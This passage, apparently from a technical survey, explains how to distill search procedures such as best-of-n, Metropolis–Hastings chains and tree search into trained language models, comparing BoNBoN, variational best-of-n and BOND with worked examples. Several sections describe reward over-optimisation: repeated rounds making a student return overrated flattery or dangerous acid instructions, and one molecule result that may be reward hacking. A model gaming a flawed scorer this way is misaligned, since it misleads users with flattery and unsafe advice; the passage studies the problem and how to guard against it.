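2. Choose what to keep: the winning responses, pairs of good and bad responses, or whole search traces.
3. Train a copy of the model on this material.
4. Test the student on new prompts, with one response each and a judge that the search did not use.
5. If a search with the student still finds better responses, start again with the student as the base model.

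Rejection-sampling fine-tuning runs one round of search and trains the model on only the winning responses. Expert iteration repeats this cycle, with the search as the expert. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) lists RAFT and Llama 2, both from 2023, among the earlier projects that fine-tuned language models on best-of-n responses.

The test in step 4 should score the base model and the student, each with and without search. The student's score with search is not enough to work out how much the student learned or how much further search would add. Suppose the base model solves 40% of problems alone and 60% with search, and the student solves 54% alone and 63% with search. The student has then learned 14 of the 20 percentage points that search added, and using search again would add another 9.

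Training on correct search results favours easy problems. Suppose the model solves an easy problem half the time and a hard one 1% of the time. If the developer generates 16 responses to each and keeps all the correct ones, the easy problem yields eight training examples on average and the hard one yields 0.16, a ratio of 50 to 1. Keeping at most one response per problem reduces the ratio to about 7 to 1, but the student still learns nothing from problems the search never solves. RL has the same weakness, since a GRPO group in which every response fails has equal rewards and so provides no signal for improving the model.

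This failure is harder to notice with graded scores because best-of-n always returns a candidate, even when all of them are poor. Training on that candidate makes the model more likely to write that way. Requiring a minimum score on each objective keeps such candidates out of the training set. Concentrating the search where the model is weak also helps. The spoken dialogue project scores the model's turns in real conversations and generates alternatives only for the lowest-scoring ones.

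### Responses, pairs or whole traces

| What the developer keeps | Training method | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response the search returned | Next-token prediction | Simple, and works with any search | Slow progress, because the losing responses go unused |
| The best and worst responses | A pairwise loss such as DPO | Also shows the model what to avoid | The probability of both responses can fall |
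| The whole trace, with failed attempts and revisions | Next-token prediction | Can teach the model to recover from mistakes | Longer outputs that may repeat useless steps |

The choice of search also determines the student's target. A student trained on best-of-n winners has the best-of-n distribution as its target, which changes with n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a bound guaranteeing that soft best-of-n samples from a large pool approximately follow the tilted distribution. Samples from a converged Metropolis–Hastings (MH) chain, such as the QAlign chain of Faria and Smith, also approximately follow it. A student trained on either kind of sample has the same target as RL with a KL penalty. A student trained on majority-vote answers would learn to give the most common answer every time.

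### Two directions of KL divergence

Even with the same target, imitation and RL are different kinds of training. Let s be the distribution of responses from the search and q the student's distribution. Imitation minimises the forward KL divergence:

KL(s‖q) = E_s[log s(y)] − E_s[log q(y)]

Here E_s is an average over responses from the search. The first term does not depend on the student, so the developer only has to maximise the student's average log-probability of the saved responses, which is what ordinary next-token training does. This does not require knowing s(y) or running the scorer again.

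RL minimises the reverse divergence, KL(q‖s), which is an average over the student's own responses. If s is the tilted distribution, minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the penalised reward. Each training step needs new responses from the student and a scorer to rate them.

If the student can represent s exactly, both directions have the same optimum. Otherwise they lead to different compromises. Suppose a search returns two answers to the blocked-drain question equally often. One advises calling a plumber and ends with what to say on the phone, while the other recommends a drain cleaner and ends with a warning about fumes. Suppose also that the student is very weak and chooses an answer's ending independently of its opening.

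The forward divergence is smallest when the student uses each opening and each ending half the time. This student gives both good answers, but half of its responses are mismatched, and a quarter of all its responses recommend a drain cleaner without the warning. The reverse divergence is infinite for any student that produces a mismatch, so the best student always gives the same one of the two good answers. Each student is 0.69 nats from the search, measured by the divergence it minimizes. Imitation can therefore create unsafe combinations that are absent from the training data, while RL can discard a good answer.

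### Best-of-n as an RL problem

For best-of-n, the reverse direction requires a reward. Let F(y) again be the probability that a base-model response scores no higher than y. When individual responses are very unlikely, best-of-n multiplies the base probability p(y) by about n·F(y)ⁿ⁻¹. Substituting this for s gives

KL(q‖s) = KL(q‖p) − (n − 1)·E_q[log F(y)] − log n

Minimising it is the same as RL with the reward log F and β = 1/(n − 1). Sessa and colleagues derive a version of this result, as does *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024).

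Like best-of-n, the reward depends only on how the responses rank. It penalises bad responses more than it favours excellent ones. Moving from the 10th to the 20th percentile raises log F by 0.69, while moving from the 80th to the 90th raises it by 0.12. InfAlign's reward for best-of-4 has the opposite emphasis, but a student answers only once, so no search discards its bad responses.

Because the drain question has only four possible responses, the calculation must use the exact ratio between best-of-n and base probabilities instead of the approximation. With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety and n = 4, the log of this ratio rises by 4.7 from D, the suggestion to use whatever is under the sink, to A, the advice to call a plumber. It rises by another 1.8 from A to B, the drain cleaner with a short warning, and by 0.6 from B to C, the acid instructions. The steps from D to A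 and from B to C raise the combined score equally, but the student gains far more from the first.

### BoNBoN: learning from the best and the worst

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, explain why best-of-n is a good training target. They treat scores as continuous and show that, at a given KL divergence from the base model, the distribution with the highest win rate is a tilted distribution with the response's percentile as its reward. At the same KL divergence, best-of-n comes within one percentage point of that win rate for every n.

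They then compare three ways to train a student. The first is next-token training on the winners. The second uses the best and worst of the n responses and minimises

[log(q(best)/q(worst)) − log(p(best)/p(worst)) − m]²

where the margin m is how much best-of-n itself raises the log-odds of the best response against the worst, on average. Best-of-n multiplies probabilities by n·Fⁿ⁻¹, so m is n − 1 times the average difference in log F. For n independent responses, log F averages −1/n for the best and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst, which gives

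m = (n − 1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 8, m is 18.2 nats. The formula leaves no regularisation strength to tune.

However, the loss depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero if the winner's log-probability stays the same and the loser's falls by 18.2, but also if the winner's falls by 10 and the loser's by 28.2. In the second case, the lost probability has to go to other responses, and Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long ones. Their third method, BoNBoN, therefore adds the next-token loss on the winners, which keeps the winners' probability high. This term has a weight of only 0.005 because the two losses differ greatly in size.

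They tested all three on dialogue and summarisation with Pythia-2.8B and eight responses per prompt. Training on winners alone barely improved on the starting model. In dialogue, BoNBoN reached a win rate of about 85%, close to the theoretical 89% for best-of-8, with little change in response length. Some DPO and IPO models with similar win rates nearly doubled the average length. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these changes, so developers who want short responses should measure length directly.

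The same reward model labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment shows how well the student imitates the search but can't show whether either one exploits the reward model.

### Variational best-of-n and BOND

Amini and colleagues optimise the reverse divergence with PPO. Before training, they estimate F for each prompt by scoring a sample of base-model responses. After that, n is only a number in the objective, so a developer can move from best-of-10 to best-of-100 without generating ten times as many responses, though estimates of F near the top of the range still need a large enough sample. In their smaller experiment, using 32 responses per prompt took ten minutes on one A100 graphics card and gave results competitive with larger samples.

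That experiment steered a GPT-2 model toward positive film reviews. Amini and colleagues trained models with each method at several strengths, plotted the results against KL divergence, and counted how many points on the trained models' Pareto front came from each method.

| Method | Share of front, win rate | Share of front, average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
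| PPO on the ordinary reward | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

These shares do not measure how large the differences were, and a method with many similar runs can make up much of a front. BoNBoN's low share contrasts with its success in Gui and colleagues' own tests, so the ranking of distillation methods is not settled. In both papers, training on winners alone works poorly.

In a summarisation test with Pythia-2.8B, Amini and colleagues used a larger reward model as a separate judge. With n = 100, the student beat ordinary PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and roughly matched it at 0.75 and 1. Best-of-100 itself beat every trained model at all four temperatures, so distillation removed the extra work per request but lost part of the quality.

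BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, combines both directions:

(1 − b)·KL(s‖q) + b·KL(q‖s)

They tested it on news summaries with a T5 model and n = 8. Training on a mixture of forward and reverse KL (b = 0.5) reduced both divergences, whereas training on either one alone did little to reduce the other. The mixture raised the average log-percentile of the student's responses about as much as reverse KL alone, and more than forward KL alone.

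Theory gives some guidance on when a trained model can replace the search. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, by Seamus, Raman and colleagues, compares fine-tuning on good responses with training a reward model for best-of-n, using bit-string generation as a test case. Under the assumption that the class of models being trained contains a correct one, fine-tuning has the advantage because longer responses slow its learning less. If that assumption fails, the better method depends on how it fails.

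### Repeating the cycle

If a model is trained to imitate best-of-n perfectly, a single response from it has the same distribution as the best of n responses from the original model. Running best-of-n on the trained model is then equivalent to running best-of-n² on the original, and M rounds of this training are equivalent to best-of-nᴹ. Eight perfect rounds of best-of-2 are therefore equivalent to best-of-256, but each round needs only two candidates per prompt.

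J-BOND, the practical version of Sessa and colleagues' method, trains the student on best-of-2 responses from an anchor, a slowly moving average of the student's own past weights. For each prompt, the algorithm generates two anchor responses and one student response. It trains the student to imitate the higher-scoring anchor response, and penalises the student's response by log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses.

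The number 16 makes the average reward equal the ideal reward, log F, for a median response. A median response loses to both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4 = −log 2, which is log F at F = 1/2.

With Gemma 7B, J-BOND had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than REINFORCE, a simple RL algorithm, at any of the four penalty strengths tried. The comparison used reward-model scores, which do not measure how people would rate the responses. J-BOND's reward kept rising throughout the run, so a developer has to decide when to stop. Google used J-BOND for several released models, including Gemma 1.1.

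Adding rounds therefore has the same effect as searching over more samples, and carries the same risk of over-optimisation. On the drain question with weights of 0.6/0.4, three rounds of best-of-4, each learned perfectly, amount to best-of-64. The student goes from mostly returning the compromise, B, to nearly always returning the acid instructions.

Scorer errors compound in the same way. In the business plan example, best-of-44 was the best setting for the base model. If a student learns to match its results and the developer then runs best-of-44 on the student, the result is equivalent to running best-of-1,936 on the base model, which returns the overrated flattery 86% of the time. The developer has to recalibrate the setting with trusted judgements in every round, because one that was right for the base model can be badly wrong for its student.

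Distillation lets developers correct the scorer's mistakes before any user sees the results. A reviewer or a stronger judge can remove flattering winners from the training set once per training run, instead of checking every request. In the business plan example, only about 4% of the first round's winners are flattering, and removing them would leave almost nothing but useful criticism. The student may still produce some flattery, so its own responses also need checking.

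*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) gives an example of expert iteration outside language, with a model that proposes actions in a simulated environment. The search draws 100 candidates, simulates the first 20 time steps of each, discards any that fail, and executes the one with the highest simulated reward plus predicted future value. Each round collects data from 1,000 new problems and trains both the policy and the value predictor for 10,000 steps. Older data stay in the training set with a weight of 0.8ʲ after j rounds, so data from five rounds earlier count about a third as much as new data. The plotted results come from policies running with the search, so they don't show how well the policies act without it.

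### Traces that include mistakes

Final responses leave out the search steps that led to them. Wei and Kim (2026) prove in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* that this omission can make a very large difference in a simple model of reasoning.

The model must find a target in a maze. A fork leads to W branches with different endpoints, only one of which is the target. Each branch has K pairs of junctions in a row, and L parallel paths connect the two junctions in each pair. The model chooses its next move based only on its current position and direction. Before post-training, it picks at random among the available moves.

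One student is trained on shortest paths to the targets. It learns to move forward with certainty, but its backward moves stay random because these paths never return from a dead end. Whenever it turns around by chance on the way to the fork, it goes all the way back to the dead end. For K = 15 and L = 5, the probability that it gets from a dead end to the fork without turning around is (5/36)¹⁵, about one in seven trillion. Wei and Kim give an expected search time on the order of W·Lᴷ steps.

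An RL-trained model receives a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for every step. It learns to go straight back from a dead end, and its search time is on the order of W·K steps. In simulations with 15 branches, the search time settled at 900 steps. Wei and Kim prove that a student trained on this model's complete traces, including dead ends, also needs only on the order of W·K steps. Ordinary next-token training can therefore teach efficient backtracking if the traces contain it.

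The proof concerns a model with almost no memory and a maze of one particular shape, so the exponential gap may not carry over to language models. It also depends on an RL run having already produced good traces.

An external search can supply part of what the first student, trained on shortest paths, lacks. If a controller prevents this student from repeating a move, it needs only on the order of W·K·L steps. *Step-by-Step Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar, 2026) divides the work similarly on real optimisation problems. A tree search explores different partial solutions, and the language model learns only the steps on the best path found.

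One of their tasks is the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Their search discards steps that break a constraint and merges differently worded steps that make the same choice. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and no training, these two changes had a large effect across four kinds of problem.

| Search | Within 5% of the best value | Constraints met |
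|---|---|---|
| Both changes | 12.2% | 72.8% |
| Without discarding invalid steps | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| Without merging duplicates | 5.1% | 19.8% |

Astorga and colleagues then ran the search on 1,000 training problems at each of four difficulty levels, starting with the easiest, and fine-tuned the model on every step of the best solutions. On the hardest knapsack problems, the trained model found many more high-value solutions than the original. It came close to a model trained with the help of an exact solver, especially on the easier levels. These results are encouraging for tasks with a reliable evaluator but no fast solver. However, the models used 16 rounds of tree search in the test that counted their solutions, and the researchers did not compare their method with RL on the same problems.

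None of these traces came from an MH chain. In a converged MH chain, detailed balance makes each change as common as its reverse, so a student trained on all accepted revisions would learn to make responses worse as often as better. It would also have to imitate decisions that depended on a scorer it cannot see. The final responses are more suitable training data, preferably from many prompts, because neighbouring responses in one chain are so similar. To teach revision, a developer could keep only the revisions that raised the score, but the student would then no longer learn to sample from the tilted distribution.

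### A short distillation before RL

Distillation can also serve as a starting point for RL. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) tested this in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, using a small language model that designs drug-like molecules by writing them as strings of characters.

They first trained the model to write molecules with properties stated in the prompt, such as weight or solubility in fat. To steer it toward a new reward, their method takes m property lists from real molecules, computes the reward of each list and standardises the rewards. It then changes the log-probability of every possible next token v after the partial molecule h:

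log p(v | h) + (γ/m) · Σᵢ r̂ᵢ · [log p(v | h, listᵢ) − log p(v | h)]

Here r̂ᵢ is the standardised reward of list i, and γ sets the strength of the guidance. The guidance raises the probability of tokens that the model favours when prompted for a high-reward molecule, and lowers the probability of those it favours when prompted for a low-reward one. This approximates tilting the token probabilities by the expected final reward, without training a value function. The method needs m + 1 passes through the model per token, and it can choose only among tokens that are reasonably likely under the unguided model.

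Nearly all of the 24 rewards combined several properties. On the scale below, 0 is the unguided model's reward and 1 is the reward of the best property list that Peysakhovich and Berman could find by inspection.

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, 8 lists | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Guidance, 64 lists | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| RL, 500 steps | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| RL, 1,000 steps | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| RL, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 |
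| Best properties stated in the prompt | 0.73 | 0.78 |

After 2,000 steps, RL scored higher than guidance with 64 lists on 16 rewards, lower on seven and the same on one. A few rewards without an upper limit raised RL's mean considerably, including one where it scored 2.84 by producing molecules very unlike the training data. Peysakhovich and Berman could not tell whether this was reward hacking or legitimate optimisation. They also tuned RL separately for each reward but used the same guidance settings for all of them.

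For the distillation, the student wrote molecules, and the guided model, using eight lists, computed token probabilities at every position. The student minimised the forward KL divergence from the guided model, token by token. Forward KL therefore does not require text written by the guided model. The student got more information from each molecule than a single score would give, because it also learned from the probabilities of tokens it had not chosen.

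Fifty such steps made the median reward rise much faster during subsequent RL. The best score among four samples also kept rising during RL, so the gain did not come only from making a single sample more reliable. Longer distillation added little and eventually made the student diverge. Alternating distillation with RL helped on some rewards in the first 1,000 steps but was generally unstable, probably because RL changed which molecules the model generated, while what it had learned about how properties relate to molecules became out of date. These experiments therefore support short distillation followed by RL.

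### One student per trade-off, or one for all

With several objectives, one saved pool of scored responses can supply training data for any number of weightings. Suppose a developer generates 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and scores them on every objective. The developer can then pick the best response to each prompt under each of eleven weightings, which yields 110,000 training examples without generating more responses. Training a separate student for each weighting still takes eleven runs, and each student is limited to its own trade-off.

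The alternative is to train one student that reads the weights in its prompt, as in the RL method MOC. Each training example then consists of the weights, the request and the winner for those weights. If the drain pool contains A, B and C, the winner changes with the weights, so the student can learn that the weights affect the answer. But many prompts have the same winner at every weighting, and these can teach the student to ignore the weights. Making prompts whose winner changes a larger share of the training data should help. Choosing winners by weighted sum also excludes B from the training data at every weighting, while soft best-of-n or a rule that protects the worst-served objective would include it.

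SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context, two methods that Peysakhovich and Berman compare with their own, instead train a model to produce responses with stated scores or properties. This training can also use losing candidates, since a response with low safety is a correct example of low safety. The user then has to ask for particular levels of helpfulness and safety, for example, instead of a trade-off between them.

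The last row of the molecule table shows how well stating the ideal properties can work when someone knows the best combination. It fails if that combination is rare or impossible. For a reward that favoured drug-likeness without high solubility in fat, this method scored −0.14, worse than no steering, while guidance and RL both reached 0.59.

The most useful evidence would come from training a language model on MH samples for several rewards and testing whether the student still follows new weights, but none of these experiments does this. BoNBoN, variational best-of-n and BOND each imitate best-of-n under one reward. The spoken dialogue project trains on pairs chosen by a composite score and uses GRPO on the same score as a comparison, but its student has one fixed trade-off. The molecule experiments have many trade-offs, but their teacher is guidance, and each distilled student is trained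 for one reward.

### What a student cannot inherit

A search can discard every response that breaks a rule, while a student only learns that such responses are absent from its training data. If all the training responses are acceptable and the student has a forward KL divergence of ε nats from the search, then

probability of an unacceptable response ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)

This holds because the divergence is at least log(1/a), where a is the student's total probability of acceptable responses. At ε = 0.05, which would be a very close match for long responses, up to 4.9% of outputs could still break the rule. A safety check used in the search therefore has to remain after distillation, though it needs to examine only one response unless that response fails.

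The student also becomes less likely to give alternative responses, much like a model trained by RL with a small β. After three rounds of best-of-4 at weights of 0.6/0.4, a perfect student would almost never recommend a plumber. Keeping the original model lets developers search again when the weights change, or train a new student from it.
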